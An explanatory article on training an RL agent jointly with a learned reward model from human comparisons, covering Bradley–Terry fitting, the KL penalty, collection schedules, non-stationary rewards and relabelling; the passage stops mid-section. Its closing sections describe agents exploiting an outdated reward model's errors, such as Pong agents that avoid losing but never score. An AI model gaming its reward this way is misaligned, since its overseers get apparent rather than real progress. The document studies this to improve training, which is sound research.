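# Training an agent and its reward model together from human comparisons

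## The agent, the labellers and the reward model

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. At each step the agent receives an observation of its surroundings and takes an action. Its policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action, and a sequence of observations and actions is called a trajectory. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a thermostat. The observation is the room's temperature, the actions are turning the heater on and turning it off, and the reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. At first the policy switches the heater at random and the temperature swings wildly. Over many attempts, the actions that led to more reward become more probable, until the heater comes on when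 the room is cold and goes off when it is warm.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) replaces a hand-written reward with a learned one. People look at two samples of the agent's behaviour and say which is better. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict their answers, and its score for any behaviour becomes the agent's reward. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind showed in 2017 that this works for simulated robots and Atari games, and it later became a standard step in training chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. In its fullest form, the agent, the labellers and the reward model all work at the same time, and each affects the other two.

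### Why people compare behaviours

The thermostat's reward fits on one line, but few interesting tasks have a reward that simple. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that scrambles an egg. The reward would have to be a formula over the robot's sensor readings, and it isn't clear how to write one. A rough formula is risky because an agent can score well on it without doing what its designer wanted. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) adds that the problem gets worse as tasks become more complex, and that social norms are especially hard to put into an engineered reward.

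Demonstrations are one way round this, but they need someone who can do the task. Nobody can show a simulated robot with many joints and a very non-human body how to move, though most people can recognise good movement when they see it. A person could in principle reward every action directly, but these agents need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. The reward model is used to extend a small amount of human judgement to all of that experience. In the 2017 experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions.

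Labellers give comparisons rather than scores mainly because people compare more consistently than they score. Christiano and colleagues noticed this with robot videos, and Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) noticed it again with text in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. Comparisons may also have an advantage that has nothing to do with people. When Christiano and colleagues fitted the reward model to exact numerical totals from the simulator, it did much worse on the robot tasks than one fitted to comparisons, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much. In Atari, where they had clipped the rewards to a narrow range, neither kind of data was consistently better.

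### Three processes running at once

The policy and the reward model in the 2017 system are separate neural networks, and three processes keep them going.

The first is the agent's training. The agent acts in its environment and produces trajectories, the reward model predicts a reward for each step, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the total predicted reward. The agent never sees the game's score. Christiano and colleagues blacked out the score display and stopped telling the agent when it had lost a life or when a robot had fallen over, because even that would have given it information about the task.

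The second process turns trajectories into comparisons. It cuts out short segments, pairs them up and shows each pair to a labeller as two clips of one to two seconds. The labeller picks the left clip, the right clip, "tie" or "can't tell". The contractors' instructions were plain. They were to choose the clip "in which better things happen", with a few lines on what that meant for each task; for Hopper, a one-legged robot, the first priority was movement to the right, and height broke ties. An answer took three to five seconds on average. A database stores the two segments together with the answer, counts a tie as half a vote for each segment, and drops the pairs that the labeller couldn't judge. (Which pairs to show is a problem in itself. Christiano and colleagues favoured those on which several copies of the reward model disagreed.)

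The third process fits the reward model to the comparisons collected so far and hands the updated parameters to the agent.

Trajectories pass from the agent to the labellers, comparisons pass from the labellers to the reward model, and the reward model's parameters pass back to the agent. These processes run asynchronously, so none waits for the others to finish. While a contractor spends four seconds comparing two clips, the agent keeps playing and its policy keeps changing under its current reward model, so the stored label concerns the behaviour of a slightly older policy. In the Atari experiments, the reward model typically processed one stored label for every ten agent steps, cycling through the latest 3,000 labels so that new ones kept enough weight. Only the start was sequential. Labellers first compared 500 pairs of segments from an untrained policy, and the reward model trained on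 these comparisons before the agent began training, which made the agent less likely to learn something irreversibly bad from an untrained reward model.

### From answers to numbers

Labellers never supply a number, and the agent needs one at every step. The bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning pairwise preferences into scores. Write $R_1$ for the sum of the predicted rewards over the first segment and $R_2$ for the sum over the second. The predicted probability that a labeller prefers the first is

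$$\hat P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_1-R_2)}}.$$

Chess ratings work in the same way, with the gap between two players' Elo points used to estimate the probability that one beats the other. If the two segments have equal sums, the formula gives 50%. If the first sum is larger by 1, it gives $2.718/3.718$, or about 73%. A gap of 3 gives 95%. Only the gap matters, so adding the same constant to both sums doesn't change the probability, and the scale of the rewards is partly arbitrary. Christiano and colleagues therefore rescaled the rewards to a fixed mean and spread before the agent used them.

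Fitting the reward model means choosing its parameters so that these probabilities match the labellers' answers. The measure of mismatch is the cross-entropy loss, summed over all stored comparisons:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum \Big[\mu(1)\log \hat P(1 \succ 2) + \mu(2)\log \hat P(2 \succ 1)\Big].$$

Here $\mu(1)$ is 1 if the labeller chose the first segment, 0 if the labeller chose the second and ½ for a tie. For the pair with a gap of 1, if the labeller also prefers the first segment, the loss is $-\log 0.73$, about 0.31, and training widens the gap a little. If the labeller prefers the second, the loss is about 1.31 and training narrows the gap, with a gradient nearly three times as large (0.73 against 0.27). Over many similar pairs, the gradients cancel when labellers choose the first segment 73% of the time, the rate predicted by a gap of 1.

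People also press the wrong key sometimes, even when the right answer is obvious. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming a 10% chance that any given answer is random. The prediction for a gap of 1 then becomes $0.9 \times 0.73 + 0.1 \times 0.5$, or about 71% instead of 73%. The correction matters more when the gap is large. Under the plain formula, a gap of 10 makes the prediction almost certain, so one slip by a labeller would count as overwhelming evidence that the reward model is wrong. With the correction, the prediction can never exceed 95%. The 10% figure looks reasonable, if slightly generous to the labellers. A random answer is right half the time, so the assumption amounts to a 5% error rate on clear-cut pairs, and *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), a follow-up with human labellers, reports mistake rates between 5% and 10%.

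The labellers judged whole clips, but the reward model scores each step. An Atari segment has 25 steps, so a difference of 1 between two clips' total scores might be 0.04 at every step, or it might all come from the one step where a ship explodes. A single comparison can't show which. The reward model has to learn how to divide the score among steps from many comparisons, and it then applies what it has learned to every observation and action the agent produces, including kinds that no labeller has seen.

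### The language-model version

In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to text, using GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, to continue passages in a given style and to summarise articles. A prompt replaces the starting situation, and a response replaces the segment. This setting is in some ways simpler than a game because, as Lambert explains, the whole response usually counts as one action with one score and doesn't affect which prompt comes next. The labellers in the 2019 experiments chose the best of four responses, to get more out of the time spent reading each prompt. The formula extends to this case by making the probability of choosing a response $e^{r}$ for that response divided by the sum of $e^{r}$ over all four. The reward model started as a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number.

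The larger difference is in where the agent begins. A simulated robot starts by flailing, and it has nothing to lose. A language model is already a fluent writer, and training that chases reward alone can wreck that. Ziegler and colleagues therefore trained the policy on a modified reward:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\rho(y\mid x)},$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for response $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi$ is the current policy and $\rho$ is the reference policy, in this case the language model before reinforcement learning. The subtracted term is the KL penalty. Suppose training has made a response ten times as probable as it was under the reference policy. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the response loses $0.1 \times \log 10$, about 0.23, from its score. A response that has become less probable gains a little. Averaged over the policy's responses, the term equals $\beta$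 times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. A larger $\beta$ holds the policy closer to its starting point.

The penalty keeps some variety in the responses and makes the policy less likely to produce text on which the reward model's scores are unreliable. In the style tasks it was also part of the task definition, since the labellers judged only style and the penalty was needed to keep the responses coherent and on topic.

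### Offline, periodic and online collection

The 2017 system gathered comparisons throughout training, which is one of three options. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) defines all three in a way that makes them easy to compare.

| Collection | Timeline |
|---|---|
| Offline | Starting policy produces responses → labellers compare them all → fit the reward model → train the agent → stop |
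| Periodic | Starting policy produces responses → labellers compare them → fit the reward model → train the agent → the new policy produces responses → labellers compare them → refit → train again → … |
| Online | Current policy produces a small batch → labellers compare it → adjust the reward model slightly → adjust the policy slightly → next batch → … |

Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind collected comparisons in batches of 64 prompts. In online collection, they updated both networks after every batch. In periodic collection, they waited for 400 batches, or 25,600 comparisons, and then retrained both networks from their starting points, fitting the reward model to all the comparisons gathered so far. Shorter periods give better results but require more computation, because both networks must be retrained more often.

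Papers use the term "online" loosely. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) uses "iterative online RLHF" for repeated rounds of fitting, training and fresh labelling, which is periodic collection in the sense above. What Ziegler and colleagues called online collection falls between periodic and fully online collection. Labels arrived throughout training and they never restarted the policy from the beginning, but they refitted the reward model only 19 times.

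Offline collection is the simplest to run, because the labellers can finish before the agent's training begins. But every comparison is of behaviour from the starting policy. As training moves the agent away from that policy, the reward model has to score behaviour unlike anything in its data, a mismatch known as distribution shift. When Christiano and colleagues tested offline collection on the game Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score any. Periodic and online collection counter the shift with on-policy data, which comes from the current policy. Lambert notes that, for chatbots, people use the term more loosely, for data from the same family of models. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), production systems keep updating both the preference data and the reward models.

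### Simulated labellers

Much of the evidence about this kind of training comes from experiments in which a program, called a simulated labeller, made all the comparisons instead of people.

Researchers use simulated labellers partly because they answer at once, so a run can be repeated many times while varying one thing at a time. The more important reason is that researchers can't observe the true reward, meaning whatever the labellers' preferences are supposed to express, when the labellers are people. When a known function gives the answers, they can check at any moment whether the agent is really improving or only scoring higher on the reward model.

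In games and robot tasks, the function is usually the task's original reward, which is hidden from the agent. The simulated labeller prefers whichever segment earned more of it. Text has no built-in score, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in place of the human. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters, and the reward models trained on its labels had between 3 million and 3 billion. The gold model was deliberately larger because one of the same size might be too easy to imitate, whereas human preferences, as *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains, are too complex for a network of limited capacity to capture fully.

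The simplest simulated labellers never make mistakes, though real labellers do. Gao and colleagues' gold model always picks the response with the higher score. Asghari and colleagues' simulator, built on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, chooses at random according to the Bradley–Terry probabilities, so it picks the lower-scoring response 27% of the time when the scores differ by 1. Lee and colleagues built labellers with particular faults, such as giving the wrong answer 10% of the time or weighting the end of a clip too heavily. The two algorithms they tested did fairly well with correct labels but often poorly with wrong ones.

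Noise in the labels can affect the results of training. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) prompted GPT-4 to compare responses and found that it agreed with human labellers 65% of the time, against 66% between one human and another. But training on its labels gave qualitatively different results on overoptimisation, which is training that keeps raising predicted reward while true reward stalls or falls. They got closer to human behaviour by mixing 13 simulated labellers and flipping a quarter of the answers at random. The ranking of training methods under this simulation closely matched the ranking under human feedback, which cost about 50 times as much.

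A ranking of methods averages over thousands of answers, so simulated labellers can get it right while often getting single answers wrong. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 530 people talk to four chatbots and rank them, then asked GPT-4o to play each person and rank the same conversations. The simulated rankings reproduced the overall standing of the four chatbots almost exactly. But GPT-4o named a person's favourite only 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing and 69% for the person's own ratings. GPT-4o was an old model by then, and a newer one might do better. For now it seems fair to trust simulated labellers to show whether one method beats another, but to be more careful about using them to predict how many labels real people would need, or which mistakes they would make.

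Simulation makes the training loop easier to study because the labeller is a fixed function, so any change during training must come from the policy or the reward model, which depend on each other. The agent's reward depends on the reward model, so the same behaviour can earn a different score after a refit. The reward model's data depend on the agent, because labellers can compare only behaviour that some policy has produced. Offline collection removes this second dependency, which *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) expresses formally as the fitted reward model having no influence on the data. With periodic or online collection, both dependencies hold, and the agent helps determine the comparisons used to fit the next reward model.

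## What a changing reward does to the agent's learning

A reward model might score a simulated robot's forward step 0.4, then score the same step from the same position 0.7 after being refitted on a few hundred more comparisons. The robot and its environment haven't changed, but what the agent had learned about the step's worth is now out of date. Such a reward is non-stationary, meaning that $\hat r_{k+1}(s,a)$ differs from $\hat r_k(s,a)$ for some situation $s$ and action $a$, where $\hat r_k(s,a)$ is the reward predicted after the $k$-th refit.

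Refitting the reward model can change a step's score, for example from 0.4 to 0.7. Averaging the two scores gives 0.55, which is neither the old reward nor the new one. Averaging does help when the reward is only noisy, because the scores then vary around a fixed average that the agent can estimate by repeating the step often enough.

Refitting a reward model changes the rewards for the agent's actions but not their physical consequences, so anything the agent has learned about keeping its balance is still true. A change in the environment, such as the floor becoming slippery, does alter those consequences. Theorists account for the two kinds of change separately. For example, the bound on the agent's estimation error in *Natural Policy Gradient for Average Reward Non-Stationary RL* (2025) has some terms for changes in the reward and others for changes in the environment.

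Labellers may also change what they want. *Controllable AI* (2026) describes a method that gives older preference data exponentially less weight. This makes sense if an old answer no longer reflects anyone's wishes. But if the reward model has changed only because it has more data, the old answers are still correct, and discounting them wastes good evidence. Christiano and colleagues dropped old labels in their Atari experiments because the agent's behaviour had changed, not because people wanted something different.

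### Harmless and harmful changes

Some refits change nearly every score without changing the agent's task. The table below has invented scores for three robot trajectories of equal length. The numbers in brackets are the same scores after normalisation, which shifts and rescales them to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1.

| Behaviour | Before | After refit A | After refit B |
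|---|---|---|---|
| Stand still | 0 (−1.22) | 3 (−1.22) | 0 (−1.22) |
| Hop forward | 1 (0) | 5 (0) | 2 (1.22) |
| Lunge and fall | 2 (1.22) | 7 (1.22) | 1 (0) |

Refit A doubles every score and adds 3. Lunging remains the best behaviour and standing still remains the worst, and normalisation cancels the change completely. Refit B makes hopping the best behaviour, so the agent has a new goal. Normalisation can't cancel this change, and shouldn't, because the point of refitting is to correct the ranking.

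Adding a constant to the reward at every step is harmless only if all trajectories have the same length. For example, ten steps with a reward of 1 each total 10, and five steps with a reward of 3 each total 15. Adding 2 to every step changes the totals to 30 and 25, so the longer trajectory now scores higher just because it has more steps. This problem didn't arise for Christiano and colleagues because their episodes no longer ended early when a robot fell over.

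Rescaling rewards can disrupt learning even though it never changes their ranking. In *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026), which trains a model to choose experiments, rewards shrink about 500-fold between early and late training. The order of preference between experiments stays the same, but an estimate of future reward learned early would be about 500 times too large later. The spread of rewards also affects learning. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that reward rises slowly when the reward model gives nearly equal scores to the responses that the starting policy produces, even if it ranks them all correctly.

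Christiano and colleagues normalised the predicted rewards to a standard deviation of 1 for the robots and 0.05 for Atari. The Atari value let them keep the learning rate and other settings that already worked with the games' real rewards. In the B-Pref benchmark, Lee and colleagues instead passed the reward model's output through a function that keeps it between −1 and 1. This limits how far any refit can move a score, but it doesn't hold the mean or the spread constant.

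A small change in the learned reward can cause a large change in the agent's behaviour. If two very different behaviours score 5.0 and 5.1, a refit that moves one score by 0.2 can reverse their order, and an agent that maximises reward will eventually switch from one to the other. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses this sensitivity to explain why several methods in its experiments fluctuated or got worse as they collected more comparisons.

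### Value estimates lag behind

An agent has to judge an action by what it leads to, so most agents learn to estimate value, the total reward to expect from a situation onwards. A network called the critic usually makes the estimate. Each step into the future counts for a little less, by a discount factor $\gamma$. If a behaviour earns $r$ at every step, its value is

$$V = r + \gamma r + \gamma^2 r + \dots = \frac{r}{1-\gamma}.$$

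With a discount factor of 0.99, value is 100 times the reward per step, so a lasting change of 0.1 in that reward shifts the correct value by 10. Christiano and colleagues used 0.995 for their robots, which would make the shift 20.

The critic can't adjust to the new value immediately, because it learns partly from its own estimates. Its target for each situation is the reward just received plus $\gamma$ times its estimate for the next situation. Right after the reward model is refit, the reward is up to date, but the estimate is still based on the old reward model.

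A robot can enter one of two long corridors. The left one gives a reward of 1 per step and the right one gives 0.95, so with a discount factor of 0.99 their values are 100 and 95, and the robot goes left. Refitting the reward model then raises the right corridor's reward to 1.05 per step. Its correct value is now 105, but the critic's first new target is $1.05 + 0.99 \times 95$, or 95.1. Each pass over the corridor removes 1% of the remaining error, so the estimate needs 69 passes to exceed the left corridor's 100 and about 230 to lose 90% of its error. Those passes require experience of the right corridor, which the robot has little reason to enter.

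*Regime-Conditional Stabilisation of LLM-Augmented Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this problem in teams of agents that received an extra reward whose weights changed every episode. Training failed even though the extra reward was only about 5% as large as the main one. According to the paper, the reward changed faster than the value estimates could adapt, so an action that earned credit under one set of weights might lose it under the next. The study did not involve labellers, but a refitted reward model could cause the same problem, and its changes would affect the whole reward.

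Christiano and colleagues chose their learning algorithms with the changing reward in mind. They used trust region policy optimization (TRPO) for the robots and advantage actor-critic (A2C) for Atari. Both are on-policy methods, which learn from data collected by the current policy and discard it after each update. In the Atari runs, each update used five steps from each of 16 parallel copies of the game, so all 80 rewards were recent. A2C also sums the five rewards from each copy before adding the critic's estimate of later rewards. In the corridor example, summing five rewards would remove about 5% of the error per pass instead of 1%, and the right corridor would overtake the left after 14 passes.

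TRPO limits how far the policy can move in one update, so a wrong value estimate does less damage before the next batch of data arrives. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a later on-policy method, gets a similar effect more simply by removing the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set fraction, which was 40% in Lee and colleagues' B-Pref experiments. These methods shorten the lag and limit its effects, but they don't eliminate it. Restarting the policy and critic after each refit would, but the agent would have to learn everything again. TRPO and PPO also need a lot of experience because they discard it so quickly.

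### Old rewards in stored experience

Off-policy methods reuse past experience, so they need less new experience. Soft actor-critic (SAC), a common choice for simulated robots, keeps past steps in a replay buffer. Each entry records a situation, the action taken, the reward and the next situation, and every update uses a random sample of entries. This works very well when the reward is fixed, but when it is learned, the buffer fills up with rewards from different versions of the reward model. Two identical steps may have rewards of 0.4 and 0.7, and the critic will then settle near 0.55. More training on the same buffer won't correct the error, because the stored rewards are wrong.

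*PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) keeps the rewards in the buffer up to date by running every stored step through the new reward model after each refit and replacing the old score. The buffer already contains the situation and the action, which are all the reward model needs, so this takes some computation but no new human labels or experience. Relabelling should also help with the lag in value estimates. If the buffer holds old steps from the right-hand corridor, the critic can learn their new value without the robot going back there.

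PEBBLE also starts with pre-training, in which the agent earns reward for visiting unfamiliar situations, so that the first clips labellers see are varied. Lee, Smith and Abbeel tested the method on simulated robots with an error-free simulated labeller. With 1,400 labels, PEBBLE matched SAC trained on the true reward. A version of the 2017 method using PPO fell short of PPO trained on the true reward. The methods differ in several ways, but a separate test on a four-legged robot, Quadruped, isolated the effect of relabelling. Adding relabelling alone improved performance significantly, and adding pre-training improved it further. This is the most direct evidence that old rewards in the buffer harm learning, though it comes from one task.

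B-Pref compared PEBBLE more fairly with the PPO version, called PrefPPO. Lee and colleagues gave both methods the same kind of pre-training and the same rule for choosing pairs, and tuned each one separately for every task. They used two walking tasks and two in which a robot arm handles objects, with six kinds of simulated labeller and ten runs of each condition. They scored the walking tasks by true reward, as a fraction of what the same kind of agent earned when trained on that reward directly, and the arm tasks by success rate. PEBBLE did better than PrefPPO in most conditions, with the largest gains on the arm tasks.

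In *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024), Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues reran both methods with the B-Pref code. These are their results with an error-free labeller and the largest number of labels they tried on each task. A score of 1 means that, averaged over the whole run, training on the learned reward did as well as training on the true one.

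| Task | Labels | PEBBLE | PrefPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Button Press (arm) | 20,000 | 0.72 | 0.18 |
| Sweep Into (arm) | 20,000 | 0.53 | 0.16 |
| Cheetah (running) | 1,000 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| Walker (walking) | 1,000 | 0.85 | 1.0 |
| Quadruped (walking) | 2,000 | 0.94 | 1.1 |

PEBBLE is far ahead with the arm and behind on both walking tasks, but PrefPPO's robots didn't necessarily walk better. If one method was compared with SAC and the other with PPO, a ratio of 1.0 could mean a lower true reward than 0.85. The gap between the methods is also weak evidence about changing rewards, since both keep old scores out of the critic's training, PrefPPO by discarding old experience and PEBBLE by correcting it. PEBBLE's advantage with the arm probably comes mostly from reusing much more data.

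Metcalf and colleagues also tested more directly how much a changing reward harms learning. They froze a finished reward model and trained a new SAC agent on it from scratch. If the changes were a serious obstacle, the new agent should have done better than the one that learned while the reward was changing. On Walker it usually did slightly worse. On Quadruped it did worse, equally well or better, depending on the number of labels. The new agent did better on Quadruped when the reward model had also learned to predict the consequences of actions and had more than 200 labels. So with relabelling in place, the remaining harm from a changing reward looks modest on these tasks. The test is imperfect because a frozen reward model may fit the first agent's behaviour too closely to guide a second agent well.

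When labels were scarce, the same extra training made the reward model's scores more stable from one refit to the next, and agents trained on those scores learned better. With 500 labels or more, the difference in stability mostly disappeared and the agents' results were closer. Metcalf and colleagues attributed the better learning partly to the added stability.

Recent work on control keeps this design and mostly changes who does the labelling. In *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control* (2026), a language model compares ways of running traffic signals, and the program relabels all stored experience after every reward model update, explicitly because the reward is non-stationary. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) uses a vision-language model to rank groups of robot-arm scenes, and still alternates between updating the reward model and a SAC agent.

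### A policy that has stopped exploring

Up-to-date rewards and accurate value estimates don't help an agent learn about an action it never tries. Training makes successful actions more probable, so after a long time under the same reward, a policy may choose one action 99.9% of the time. If refitting the reward model then makes another action better, an on-policy agent will try that action only about once in a thousand chances and will be slow to learn this.

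An entropy bonus pays the agent for staying unpredictable. The entropy of a policy in a given situation is $-\sum p \log p$ over the available actions. It is 0.69 for two equally likely actions, 0.056 when the split is 99 to 1, and zero when the agent is certain to choose one of them. The agent then maximises reward plus a small multiple, $\tau$, of the entropy. For a single choice between two actions whose rewards differ by $\Delta$, the best policy picks the worse one with probability

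$$\frac{1}{1+e^{\Delta/\tau}}.$$

If $\tau$ is 0.01 and the gap is 0.05, the agent still tries the worse action 0.7% of the time. If the gap is 1, it almost never does. The bonus therefore keeps the agent trying alternatives only where the gap between scores is small relative to $\tau$. The bonus also makes normalising the rewards more important, since a refit that multiplied all rewards by 20 would turn the first case into the second.

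Christiano and colleagues used standard settings for almost everything in TRPO but adjusted the entropy bonus, setting it to 0.01 for most robots and 0.001 for Swimmer. TRPO normally relies on small policy steps to keep the agent exploring, and they thought this might not be enough with a changing reward. They didn't try removing the bonus when they tested individual components, so its contribution is unknown. It probably isn't essential, since PrefPPO's settings in B-Pref had no entropy bonus. However, PrefPPO's agents began with 32,000 steps of pure exploration, which may have partly served the same purpose. PEBBLE uses SAC, whose objective already includes an entropy term.

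### How fast the reward should change

A changing reward causes more trouble the faster it changes relative to how fast the agent learns. If the increase of 0.1 in the right-hand corridor is spread over 100 small refits, with one pass of the critic after each, the critic's error peaks at about 6.3 instead of 10. With 1,000 refits, it never reaches 1. When the reward changes slowly enough, the critic can follow it almost as if it were fixed. Timescale separation means deliberately keeping the speeds of the reward model and the agent far apart.

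One approach is to update the reward model more slowly than the policy. *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (Zeng, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) analyses a loop that updates the reward model, policy and critic together, with the smallest steps for the reward model and the largest for the critic. The reward model's steps also shrink faster than the policy's. After $k$ iterations they are proportional to $k^{-0.9}$, against $k^{-0.5}$ for the policy, so the ratio of the reward model's step size to the policy's falls about 40-fold over the first 10,000 iterations.

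The usual alternative is a nested loop, which trains the policy almost to completion, updates the reward model once and then repeats. *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* (2026) sets up the Walker and Cheetah tasks as a nested problem, with the reward model's parameters at the outer level and the policy at the inner level. Nested training is stable, but Zeng and colleagues point out that it uses a lot of experience to optimize rewards that are about to change. Someone must also decide in advance how fully to train the policy before each reward update.

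Zeng and colleagues prove that their single loop converges, and the proof depends on an entropy bonus. Without one, several policies may be equally good under the same reward, and it isn't clear which of them the reward model should adjust to. The bonus ensures a single best policy for each reward, but that policy is best for reward plus entropy rather than for reward alone, so they let the bonus fade to zero during training. This makes the guarantee much weaker. Their measure of distance from a solution shrinks roughly as $k^{-1/10}$, so halving it takes about 1,000 times as many iterations, compared with 8 times as many at the $k^{-1/3}$ rate for a constant bonus. These are worst-case bounds for problems with finitely many situations and actions. They support the conclusion that fading the bonus slows convergence, but they don't show how long to train a real system.

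The reward model can also be updated faster than the policy. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026) considers training the reward model nearly to convergence between policy updates, so that it always fits the policy's current behaviour. The scores are then as up to date as the labels allow. But the agent may face a different reward at every update, and its critic may never converge. Small policy steps help because they change the data only slightly, so the next refit should also be small. The supply of labels matters too, because a reward model fitted closely to a few new labels will also fit the labellers' mistakes.

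When the agent and the reward model learn at a similar pace, neither has a settled target, and the convergence argument for separated timescales no longer applies. Researchers have built such systems anyway. The survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) contrasts STA-RLHF, which nests the training of the language model and the reward model, with SPAC, which replaces several stages with updates on a single timescale and is more practical when preference data are scarce. The online system of Asghari and colleagues also updates both parts at the same pace, but it works well only with a small change to the policy's update rule that prevents a collapse during training. Christiano and colleagues' system began with both parts changing quickly, then slowed the supply of labels. In Atari, the labelling rate had fallen to half its initial value after 5 million frames and to a tenth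 after 45 million, so later refits of the reward model had less new data.

A reward model that is updated less often is easier to learn from, but its mistakes last longer. In B-Pref, PEBBLE was set to run for 5,000 steps between rounds of labelling on the arm tasks, 20,000 on Walker and 30,000 on Quadruped. If the reward model overrates something the agent has just begun to do on Quadruped, the agent can do more of it for up to 30,000 steps before a labeller can object. The wait is longest in a nested loop, which trains the policy until it is close to optimal under the current reward model before anyone compares the results.

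## How an outdated reward model is exploited

Between refits, an agent trains against a reward model fitted to comparisons of its past behaviour. As the policy changes, the reward model becomes outdated, and the agent starts to get reward from the reward model's errors.

Labellers compare clips from the current policy, and the reward model becomes reasonably accurate for that kind of behaviour. Training then makes high-scoring behaviour more probable, which leads the agent into situations that no labeller has judged. The reward model scores these too, and some of the scores are wrong. A score that is too low does limited damage, because the agent avoids the behaviour and at worst misses something good, but when a score is too high, the agent learns to repeat the behaviour and continues until somebody corrects the score.

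The agent doesn't have to look for errors. Training selects for high predicted reward, and predicted reward can be high because the behaviour is good or because the reward model overrates it. Gao and colleagues work out a simple case, in which predicted reward equals true reward plus independent noise, and both follow a normal distribution. The share of a predicted improvement that is real is then

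$$\frac{\text{variance of true reward}}{\text{variance of true reward} + \text{variance of noise}}.$$

If the two variances are equal, a response that scores 3 points above average is on average only 1.5 points better. The true reward still rises, but by less than predicted, so this effect alone can't explain a fall. Gao and colleagues mostly attribute a fall to errors that grow as the policy moves away from labelled behaviour. In their example, if longer answers were always better in the labelled data, the reward model may keep raising its scores for length well past the point where extra length helps.

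### One wrong score

In the earlier table, the reward model initially gave the robot a score of 1 for hopping forward (A) and 2 for lunging and falling (B). Suppose that B is worse but no labeller has seen it. Because B scores 1 higher, the reward model predicts only a 27% chance that a labeller would prefer A to B.

The labellers may easily never see B. If the starting policy produces it in one clip out of 10,000, then 500 pairs, or 1,000 clips, have only about a 10% chance of including it. An agent that trains for 50 million steps produces two million clips of 25 steps, so it would produce B about 200 times even if its policy never changed. Because B earns a high reward each time, training changes the policy to produce it more often.

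Now a labeller compares A with B. Fitting the reward model raises the score of the chosen behaviour and lowers the other by the same amount, which is the step size times the probability that the reward model had given to the opposite answer. With a step size of 1, and leaving out the allowance for random answers, a single label has these effects:

| | Score of A | Score of B | Predicted chance that A wins |
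|---|---|---|---|
| Before the label | 1.00 | 2.00 | 27% |
| After a correct label (A is better) | 1.73 | 1.27 | 61% |
| After a mistaken label (B is better) | 0.73 | 2.27 | 18% |

One correct label reverses the order and, with it, the agent's incentive. If the label is mistaken, the gap widens from 1 to 1.54. A correct label immediately afterwards would still put A narrowly ahead, at 1.55 to 1.45, so a single mistake does little lasting harm.

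How labellers answer on average matters much more, because it determines where the gap between the rewards for A and B settles. If they prefer A 90% of the time, A's reward ends up higher by $\log 9$, about 2.2. If something about B fools them into preferring it 60% of the time, B's reward ends up higher by 0.4, and asking the same people again only makes that estimate more precise.

In a real network, the two scores come from shared parameters, so a label on one lunge also changes the scores of similar movements, usually for the better.

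### Why a score can be wrong

In the example, B's score was wrong because labels were missing, and a new comparison supplies them. By default, neural networks extrapolate from whatever they have learned, as with length. In principle, a reward model could avoid the problem by giving every unfamiliar behaviour an average score, since the agent would then have no reason to prefer unfamiliar behaviour.

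A score can also be wrong because the reward model is too weak to represent the true reward. In the 2017 Atari experiments, the reward model received only the last four observations. If two situations look the same over those four observations, it must give them the same score, even if an earlier event makes one better. A correct label then improves the score in one situation and worsens it in the other, so new comparisons shift the error between them without removing it. Fixing this kind of error requires a larger network or one that receives more information.

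An agent can still learn to play well when its reward model fits poorly. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* reports that in the racing game Enduro, the reward model's loss stayed at more than four times the lowest possible value. The game awards points continuously for speed, and the reward model missed most of the small differences between similar clips, but it captured important events such as crashes, and the agent learned to play well. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the agents never learned to come up for air. One reason was that comparisons don't show how much better one clip is than another. Comparing rewards of 10 and 11 produces the same label as comparing 10 and 100, so the reward model can learn the difference in size only through comparisons with clips that have intermediate rewards.

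Labeller mistakes are the third source of error, and the only one that new comparisons can make worse. Random mistakes mostly average out, but mistakes that labellers share don't. At the rates seen with human labellers, random mistakes made little difference in most of the nine Atari games, though they did serious damage in Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are so rare that few comparisons are informative.

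### What happens when feedback stops

If missing labels cause much of the exploitation, it should get worse when labellers stop answering. Two Atari experiments tested this.

Christiano and colleagues removed parts of their system one at a time, and in one version they gathered all the comparisons at the start of training. They used the usual 5,500 comparisons from an error-free simulated labeller and averaged the results of three runs per game. This version produced Pong agents that avoided losing points but never scored, and whose rallies repeated the same sequence of movements indefinitely.

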